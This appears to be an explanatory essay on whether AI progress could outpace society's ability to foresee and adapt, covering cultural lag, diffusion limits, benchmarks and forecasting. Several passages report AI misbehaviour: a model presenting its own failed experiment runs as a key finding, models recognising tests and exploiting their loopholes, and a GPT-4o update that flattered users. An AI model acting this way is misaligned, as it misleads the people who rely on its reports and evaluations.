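# Whether AI progress could outpace society's ability to foresee and adapt, without strong AI or a singularity

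## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work otherwise requiring human intelligence, such as translating a text, writing a program or judging an image. One worry is that AI could do lasting harm by improving and spreading too quickly for people and institutions to foresee its effects or adjust to them in time. This claim differs from the better-known fear that a machine will outthink humanity and take control, because it does not depend on any machine ever matching the human mind.

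Official bodies now routinely assert parts of this claim. When an independent scientific panel on AI published its preliminary findings in July 2026, the United Nations (2026) announced that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: AI systems improve rapidly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits may leave people exposed. Neither statement establishes how lasting the damage from such a gap would be, or what kind of AI it would take to cause it.

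Set out in full, the claim has five premises:

1. AI improves fast and spreads fast.
2. Nobody can foresee its effects well enough to prepare for them.
3. Societies adjust only at limited speeds.
4. Some of the harm that occurs before they have adjusted is beyond repair.
5. None of this requires strong AI or a singularity.

Premise 1 covers two quantities, capability and diffusion. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Diffusion is the spread of a technology's use through firms, institutions and daily life. A mediocre capability in wide use may affect far more people than a remarkable one that stays in a laboratory. Adaptation, the subject of premise 3, means changes in society that reduce the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. For example, when software can imitate voices, a bank can adapt by no longer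 accepting a voice on the telephone as proof of identity, which reduces the harm even though the software is as good as before.

Premises 1 and 3 matter only in comparison with each other, since fast change does no special damage to a society that adjusts even faster. Premise 2 is needed because a society that adjusts slowly but sees far ahead could start early.

Premise 4 matters because if people could repair all the damage once they had caught up, the gap would do harm, perhaps a great deal, but only temporarily. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available once it has happened. Electricity meets that standard, because so much now depends on it that removing it would probably kill people on a huge scale. Premise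 4 therefore requires harm as well as permanence, since a change can be irreversible without being harmful.

The last premise sets the claim's scope. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone hold that AI could have very large effects on society without reaching human-level cognitive ability, so they prefer the term "transformative AI". If they are wrong, the claim about pace becomes part of the older argument about superhuman machines.

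### Machine learning, frontier models and agents

Most of the AI at issue comes from machine learning. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules the computer follows, whereas in machine learning a person writes a procedure that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. To train a language model, developers have the program predict the next word in a passage, compare the prediction with the actual word, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The model consists of the resulting parameters and the program that uses them. Because developers don't program its abilities individually, they have to test it to find out what it can do, which is one reason to take premise 2 seriously.

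Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so it can lose that status within a year or so without changing. Larger training runs still bring gains, but an increasing share comes from work after the initial training. Developers refine a model for particular tasks, or they let it use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers, which is called inference-time scaling. A model can therefore gain abilities after its initial training, which makes it harder to say when a given capability first appeared.

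An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it act. Given a goal, it works through a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser and checking the results. A chatbot can draft a complaint about a late delivery for the customer to send, while an agent can also look up the order, send the complaint and deal with the reply. In the UN News article *AI explained*, Dickinson (2026) lists this ability to act with little supervision among the changes of just a few years. It matters for a claim about pace because the person who used to read the draft and send it limited how fast the work could go.

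### Strong AI and the singularity

"Strong AI" has two meanings. In premise 5, it means AI with general ability at or above the human level. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind rather than merely imitating one. None of the five premises depends on that thesis, since software can forge a document or displace a clerk whether or not it understands anything.

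Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means nearly the same thing. It is a system that performs at least as well as people on most or all intellectual tasks. This definition is loose, because "most" tasks and "all" tasks are very different tests, and so are matching the average person and matching the best expert. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object that terms such as AGI and "human-level AI" are poorly defined and may not capture what is most important for society. A system might do a large part of the world's office work and still fail the test for years because of a few persistent weaknesses.

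The singularity is a further step, a hypothetical point at which self-improving AI drives technological growth beyond human control. The core of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

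The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the work of progress and people's existing models of the world stop applying. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and remarked in a parenthesis that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This is close to the situation that premise 5 describes, but Vinge did not pursue it. When he imagined a world without a singularity, he pictured computer hardware levelling off, a golden age of sorts, and then an end of progress. The claim about pace concerns a case he left out, in which progress continues without a singularity and for years moves faster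 than people can absorb it.

At the end of 2026, people disagreed about whether AI was still "short of strong AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both said in July that the singularity had arrived. In February, Bengio and colleagues had called the abilities of leading systems "jagged", meaning excellent on some hard tasks and poor on some easy ones. Whether such systems qualify as strong AI therefore depends on which abilities one counts.

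### Cultural lag and future shock

The worry is older than computers. In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn developed it into a theory of "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, such as houses, factories and machines, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. In modern times material culture usually changes first, and the old adaptive culture persists for years or decades in conditions it no longer fits. The lag is the length of that period. Ogburn also had a reason to expect more lags over time. The biographical article *William Fielding Ogburn* explains that he saw inventions as new combinations of existing elements, so a larger stock of elements allows more combinations, and the stock tends to grow exponentially.

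Several things cause the delay. Somebody has to invent the new law or institution, just as somebody had to invent the machine. Most American state legislatures in Ogburn's day met only every two years. And the people who need the change are often not the ones who would have to vote for it or pay for it. Ogburn allowed that a society might adapt in advance, but he thought this would take a great deal of planning and prediction, which is an earlier form of premise 2.

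A claim of cultural lag is often an opinion, though it looks like a measurement. To say that a law came late, one has to know when it should have come, and that depends on what one thinks a good law is. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of why the concept stayed popular into the 1950s despite such criticism, concludes that the concept let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. Ogburn saw part of the problem, since he called adjustment a matter of degree and admitted that in many cases the existence of a lag was open to argument. Anyone who says that society is "behind" on AI also has to say what it is behind.

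Nearly fifty years later, the journalist Alvin Toffler shifted the worry from institutions to the individual mind in *Future Shock* (1970). He defined future shock as "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future". He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion travellers feel in a place where all the familiar cues have gone. Unlike travellers, who know they can go home, people with future shock have no familiar society to return to, because their own has changed. Toffler expected millions of ordinary people in the richest countries to suffer from it before the end of the century.

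Toffler's critics reply that he confused the speed of invention with the speed at which daily life changes. An unsigned essay, also titled *Future Shock* (1971), from a computer directory that bears the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, gives an example: nuclear power stations are a great technical advance, but someone turning on a light notices no difference. Between 1890 and 1930, by contrast, electric light, the telephone, the car, films and radio all came into common use, and they changed courtship, housework and where people lived. According to the essay, such change was much slower after about 1940. In *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), published by Resilience, the futurist Andrew Curry adds that Toffler based much of his case on the growth rates of the post-war boom, which was nearly over.

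If that is right, people had already come through a faster change in daily life than the one Toffler thought would overwhelm them. This is evidence against an overly broad version of premise 3, that any rapid change is too much. The premise could still be true of AI, because those earlier inventions took about forty years to change daily life and AI may take less time.

Slaughter (2001), in *From future shock to social foresight*, makes a different objection, that Toffler treated change as an outside force and blamed "technology" instead of the organisations that develop and sell it. Much the same objection applies to AI. Companies decide when to release models, so people could change the pace.

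### Four complaints about a technology

People easily confuse the complaints that a technology is harmful, that it is unregulated, that it is unpopular, and that it arrived too fast. Ogburn's most careful case, industrial accidents in the United States, helps distinguish them.

A technology can go on doing harm in a society that has had plenty of time to get used to it, as industrial machines did. Ogburn applied a death rate from the 1910s to earlier decades and estimated that roughly 300,000 men in industrial jobs died in accidents between 1870 and 1910. The law had begun to catch up by 1917, when 32 states had laws that compensated injured workers without a lawsuit, but by one estimate there were still about 28,000 deaths that year.

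Courts regulated the machines through the old law of negligence, which had suited small workshops and hand tools but fitted the machines badly. An injured worker had to sue, and the employer could answer that the worker had accepted the risk, had been careless too, or had suffered from a fellow worker's mistake. Unpopularity does not explain much, because the accidents multiplied while industry was drawing people in. The number of men in industrial work rose from about 3.5 million in 1870 to more than 15 million in 1910.

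A long lag between a technology and society's adjustment to it does not by itself show that the technology came too fast. One also has to show that it would have done less harm by coming more slowly, because the adjustment would then have kept up. Ogburn reckoned that the United States needed workers' compensation laws for industrial accidents by 1870 at the latest, but most states passed them only after 1910, a lag of more than forty years. The remedy was already known, since Germany had such a scheme by 1884. The obstacles in America were largely political and legal. Courts struck down several of the early laws, and the workers who stood to gain were only one of the many groups that the legislatures represented. If industrial machines had spread at half the speed, the states might just have taken longer to act.

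## How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

A new method goes from the laboratory through several steps before it changes an office, hospital or school, and these steps run at different speeds. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four of them in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, or product development, turns those methods into products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use the product. Diffusion follows, and in its later part organisations, laws and habits change to fit the technology. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk of the same title add an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

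| Stage | Example | Usual measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Product development | A code editor with AI built in | Trials that compare people working with and without the product | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
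| Diffusion | Software tailored closely to each user | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Many arguments about the pace of AI go wrong by taking a figure for one stage as evidence about another.

### Benchmark scores

Benchmark scores have improved very quickly since early 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how well a system copes with something new. Its small game-like environments come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve all the environments, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% on the standard setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier version, had already reported 99.9%.

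Humanity's Last Exam tests knowledge and reasoning at the level of an academic specialist. Experts in many disciplines wrote the questions, each with a definite answer that is easy to mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a score of 8% for the best model. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gain, because Fable 5.2 used tools and because the test's makers had removed questions that the leading models of the day could answer, which lowered the first scores. Still, models went from failing nearly all of these questions to answering about three quarters of them in less than two years.

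The same model got both November scores on ARC-AGI-3. The thirty-point difference comes from the setup around the model, and improving that setup is closer to product development than to invention. Results can therefore improve without a new model, and a single score is a poor guide to what a model can do.

Scores can also vary a lot within one game. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart report on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long stretches of play. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

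According to the same newsletter, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) scored about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Surveys of users don't capture this kind of spread, because the number of people with access to a capability can jump without any change in the number using it.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

A model may do well on benchmarks and still be unable to do a job. To see how large the difference is, Epoch AI gave models some of its own work. Mantell and Stewart describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt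 at each task and no human help.

Epoch's researchers marked the models' work against the standards they use for employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

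One of the mistakes shows why 65% may be worth much less than it sounds. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone would have had to check the experiment to notice, and that checking uses up some of the time that the automation saved.

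*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a further round in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, in the same month that it got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. If the marking in the two rounds was comparable, Anthropic's best model gained about 17 points in a month, so the failures are not evidence that progress has stopped.

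The word "none" also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the remaining tasks. The test is better evidence of the gap between impressive work and work that nobody needs to check. That gap was still considerable in autumn 2026, at least at one research organisation.

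### How many people use AI, and for how much

People have taken up generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, faster than they took up earlier technologies. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) used representative surveys of Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that 45% used it by late 2024. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI has spread faster at work than the personal computer did, and its overall use has outpaced both the computer and the internet by a wider margin. An earlier version of the paper found that use at work had spread only as fast as the computer. The Harvard Gazette (2024) puts adoption of the internet at 20% after two years and adoption of the computer at 20% after three years, the earliest point the researchers could measure.

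AI use has kept rising. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 62% of American adults were using AI in May 2026, and 45% of workers were using it for their jobs. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading systems worldwide in February 2026. Use was very uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries but probably under 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

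Chatbots may have spread faster than computers did because they were easier to get, rather than because people now learn to use new tools faster. Someone who wanted a computer in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine, while someone who wanted to try a chatbot in 2023 could open a web page on a machine they already owned.

All these figures also count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as someone who works with it all day. Measures of how heavily people use AI are much lower. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, but only 6.3% of all work hours were AI-assisted, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Respondents' own rough estimates put the time saved at 2.2% of work hours. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting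 AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of users reported using the tools every week, but only a quarter reported using them every day.

The St. Louis Fed calls AI adoption "widespread but shallow", based on a survey of nearly 14,000 workers. The researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, asked which ones they performed, and asked those who used AI at work which tasks it regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption rates above 50%, and none had a rate above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone used AI, they used it for different parts of the job.

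In May 2026, the St. Louis Fed surveyed businesses in its district, which covers all or part of seven states. *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that most firms placed themselves in the early stages of adoption. Of the firms surveyed, 34% said that a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly, and another 25% said they were testing them.

Using AI is very different from reorganising around it. A lawyer who has a chatbot tidy up a letter has adopted AI. A law firm that has software write the first draft of every contract, hires fewer junior lawyers as a result and no longer bills by the hour has reorganised around it, and would find it difficult to go back. A survey that measures only use doesn't distinguish between the two. The figures for hours and tasks suggest that in mid-2026 most users were much closer to the lawyer's kind of use than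 to the firm's.

Estimates of AI adoption depend on how surveys ask about it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one recent survey found use at work falling, while two others found it rising towards 50%. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that surveys of workers show higher adoption in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the reverse. A claim that adoption has stalled, or that one region leads, may therefore depend on which survey is used.

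### The argument that diffusion has speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society, but over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything. They also do not expect models to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain about readers who adopted their view because a new OpenAI model had disappointed them. They expect the transformation to be slow because of the later stages, so the quality of a new model should not change anyone's mind about its pace.

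The argument is roughly that a capability does good or harm only when people deploy it. To have an effect, it must go through product development, adoption and diffusion, and each stage has limits outside the AI system. Users have to learn, managers have to redesign departments, and legislatures have to change laws. A better model does not remove these limits, so faster invention mostly means that more inventions are waiting for the next stage.

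Part of the evidence comes from fields where mistakes can kill. *Prospect* magazine's account of the essay highlights hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters a great deal. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of the best-known such tool, the Epic Sepsis Model. When the researchers used only data from before a patient had received treatment or tests, the model did no better than chance. It may have been picking up doctors' own suspicions, since a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a test, and the order goes into the patient record that the model reads. A tool like this can look accurate on past cases and still be useless as an early warning, so hospitals have good reason to be slow to adopt it.

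Self-driving cars are the other case. Most driving is routine, but unusual situations keep arising, and developers discover many of them only by putting cars on the road. Because they can't put many cars on the road until the cars are safe, they have to expand a little, learn from what happens and expand again, a process that took decades. Narayanan generalizes from this case, arguing that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows product development.

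A model that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable to run unsupervised. In February 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed that developers of AI agents measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that books the right flight nineteen times out of twenty is accurate by most standards, but its owner still has to check every booking.

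For the last stage, their main precedent is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the engine with a big electric motor, kept the shaft and gained little. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. The machines no longer had to stand along the shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new jobs and managers who understood the idea. The economic historian Paul David recounts in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took about two more decades to pass half.

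The guide adds two reasons why AI might be slow even by this standard. First, earlier software has already sped up many of the steps that AI can help with, and the current bottlenecks often come from regulation or other outside constraints. Second, some changes need many parties to agree. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though everyone can see the drawbacks of not modernising it.

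Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the best-known case for slow diffusion, kept to this position in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. He denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but he expected the jobs of the future to be radically different. In November the two founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In the announcement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will, and that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

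Other observers report that daily life has changed little. Lambert calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and says most people have gained no tangible new goods from it (*When will average people feel AI's impact?*, 2026). Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

### Replies to the argument

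The sepsis example is weaker than it looks because the medical AI tool that failed had not spread slowly. Epic built it into record software that serves more than half of American patients, and hospitals used it widely before the Michigan researchers published their result. If caution in safety-critical fields worked as the argument requires, hospitals would have found the fault first. Evidently, a supplier whose software hospitals already used could get a bad tool past much of that caution.

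An AI company can send a new capability overnight to hundreds of millions of people through the phones and computers they already have, whereas electricity needed power stations, cables and motors. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that deploying a capability is different from diffusion, which depends on people adopting it. A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, but they argue that these were curious early users. A year later the number had apparently only doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

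One of their own examples suggests that "slightly" may be an understatement. They report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the kind of model automatically. One company had changed a default, without users having learned anything, so product design, and not only users' habits, had kept use low.

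A second reply is that factory owners had to rebuild to gain from electricity, but a firm can use AI agents without changing how it works. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar, all in software made for people. This reply has some merit, but the electrical precedent partly answers it, since the owners who put a motor on the old shaft didn't rebuild either, and they gained little. Present agents also still need supervision. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from the previous model's 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. An office that hands its customer records to such an agent needs someone to find the errors, and arranging for that is a small reorganisation.

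Competition may also speed up adoption, because a firm that would prefer to wait may not be able to once a rival uses AI to cut its prices. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that gains from AI lead to arms races with little value to society. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off. This does little for productivity, but AI still spreads rapidly, which is all that premise 1 requires. But the pressure to adopt is weak where an organisation has no rivals, as in air traffic control. Even among the firms in the St. Louis survey, which had faced competition for more than three years since ChatGPT appeared, most were still in the early stages of adopting AI.

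Some critics reject the comparison with past technologies altogether. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack essay, grants that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down how large the impact will be. The objection has some merit, since a change can be both slow and enormous. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it does, the limits that depend on human learning will matter much less. But this argument assumes strong AI, so it does not support the claim that progress could outpace society's ability to adapt without it.

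### How much the figures settle

The survey figures establish that people in the United States started using generative AI unusually quickly, but by mid-2026 were still using it for only a small part of their work. The two findings concern different stages of adoption, so people who cite one against the other are not contradicting each other.

The figures also support the view that institutions slow the spread of AI. The St. Louis Fed compared workers' actual use of AI with what researchers had predicted from the nature of the work. Medical secretaries and administrative assistants, who handle sensitive records, used AI at a rate of 16.8%, against a predicted 61%. Special education teachers reached 70.9%, roughly double what common measures predicted, and even laundry and dry-cleaning workers reached 49%. Workers with freedom over how they do their jobs often seem to find uses that researchers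 didn't predict.

It isn't yet clear how fast the use of AI will deepen. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan cited its use in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours as a sign that adoption happens at human speed. In the FRED Blog's series, the share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It would reach a quarter around 2041 if it kept rising by the same amount each year, or around 2032 if it kept rising by the same percentage. Less than two years of data can't distinguish the two paths, and the first would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view much better than the second. The St. Louis researchers found that workers with at least six months' experience of AI use it for more of their tasks. This suggests that use will deepen as more people gain experience, but also that each of them will need time.

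Slow institutions are also less protective than they seem. A hospital that takes years to change its procedures will be slow to adopt AI, which limits the harm AI can do there, but it will be just as slow to adjust to how patients and staff use AI on their own. The speed limits apply only to uses that have to go through an organisation, and many don't. Anyone with a phone can start confiding in a chatbot today without a manager's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this case themselves. By 2025, AI companions and "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that chatbots seem to encourage, had taken most observers by surprise.

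## What can be foreseen about systems that learn

Premise 2 holds that nobody can foresee AI's effects well enough to prepare for them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an early argument of this kind in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does.

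His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It rated each possible move on factors such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and gave each factor a weight. It periodically stopped to review its past games, worked out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and continued playing with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors and the learning procedure, but not the resulting strategy, and people who played against the program found it original.

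Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand anything such a machine does, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even if he knows how brakes work. In another of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory needs no intelligence to do this, and the harm develops over months. Wiener wrote that machines can outdo people at tasks without being more intelligent than they are, so his argument, like premise 5, does not need strong AI.

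The argument shows that people can lose control in this way, but not how often they will. For instance, a weekly sales report would have saved the owner of the bottle factory without his having to predict anything.

### How developers find a skill, and how it spreads

Like the checkers programmer, developers of current models have to test a finished model to learn what it can do. A test covers only what somebody thought to ask, and the result may be unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

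A model's skills are stored in its parameters, so once it has learned a skill, its developer can copy those parameters onto as many computers as it can pay for. When a hospital changes a procedure, each nurse has to learn the new one, and the thousandth takes about as long as the first, but once a developer has trained a model to fill in the forms for that procedure, every copy can do it on the same day.

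Faults spread in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Copying also made the fault easier to fix than bad training in a thousand nurses would be, because the company could correct every copy at once.

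Learned skill is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues note that systems able to answer expert-level science questions still had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in a long task. Wiener's checkers program had a similar weakness, playing the end of a game clumsily because it used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. Unevenness slows the replacement of human work, but it also makes forecasting harder. An employer can fairly assume that a person who passes a law exam can follow a simple office procedure, but somebody has to check whether a model can.

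The other limit is that most models learn little once they are in use, because their parameters usually stay fixed. An assistant may store notes about one customer and consult them later, but that customer's corrections don't improve the model for the next customer unless the developer collects them and trains the model again. Only what the developer taught the model spreads instantly, and somebody can test each new release before it does.

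### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of why foresight fails comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy explains Collingridge's argument. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about the effects and be able to change the technology, but these two conditions never hold at the same time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is obvious, other things have come to depend on the technology, so changing it means changing them as well.

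Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the pollution is well known, but change is slow and expensive.

This argument does not depend on speed. The dilemma applied to cars, even though they took decades to reshape cities. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) nevertheless treats the dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem, the gap between fast technological change and slower change in law. Speed does shorten the time between the first good evidence of harm and the point at which change becomes difficult.

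With chatbots, that point can come in little more than a year. In August 2025, about fifteen months after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced it with a newer model. Users attached to the old one protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model the following February. This was a mild case of entrenchment, since the delay was short and the cost to OpenAI modest.

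Collingridge thought early control would fail because people would not know what to control. The "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues adds that a government acting early may entrench a bad rule, which can become as hard to change as a technology. They illustrate how thin the evidence is with criminal uses of AI. There are many documented cases of fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are, so a minister who knows the problem exists may not know whether it doubled last year.

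Croy thinks people can foresee more about a new technology than Collingridge claimed. How much they can foresee depends on the case, he argues, and people in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of the electric car than people in 1908 could say about those of the first cars. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, societies have managed risks better when they understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new. They have done worse when the risk depended heavily on how people responded to the technology, or when its capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined. Both of these conditions apply to general-purpose AI, which makes its risks harder to manage.

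### One survey, three kinds of forecast

A forecast about AI may concern its capability, its use or its social effects. Around the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast all three for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Kind of forecast | Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
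|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Capability | SWE-Bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Capability | Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Capability | OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Capability | FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
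| Use | Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Social effect | Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of capability were more accurate than those of revenue and public concern. Revenue was nearly twice its forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its forecast.

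The comparison is limited because it includes only one question about use and one about social effect. Some forecasters also had an advantage on capability, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. On revenue, forecasters were at a disadvantage because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI calculates that even with the right figure, the higher growth rates they mentioned would have led to only about $19 billion. They still underestimated how much people would pay for AI, even though most were enthusiasts and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

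### The record on capability

Wiener reported that friends in the field expected master-level chess from a machine in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to forecast it himself. According to a marginal note in an online edition of his paper, it took about 23 years, which is within his friends' very wide range.

More recent forecasts over several years have been worse. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, including experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International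 Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

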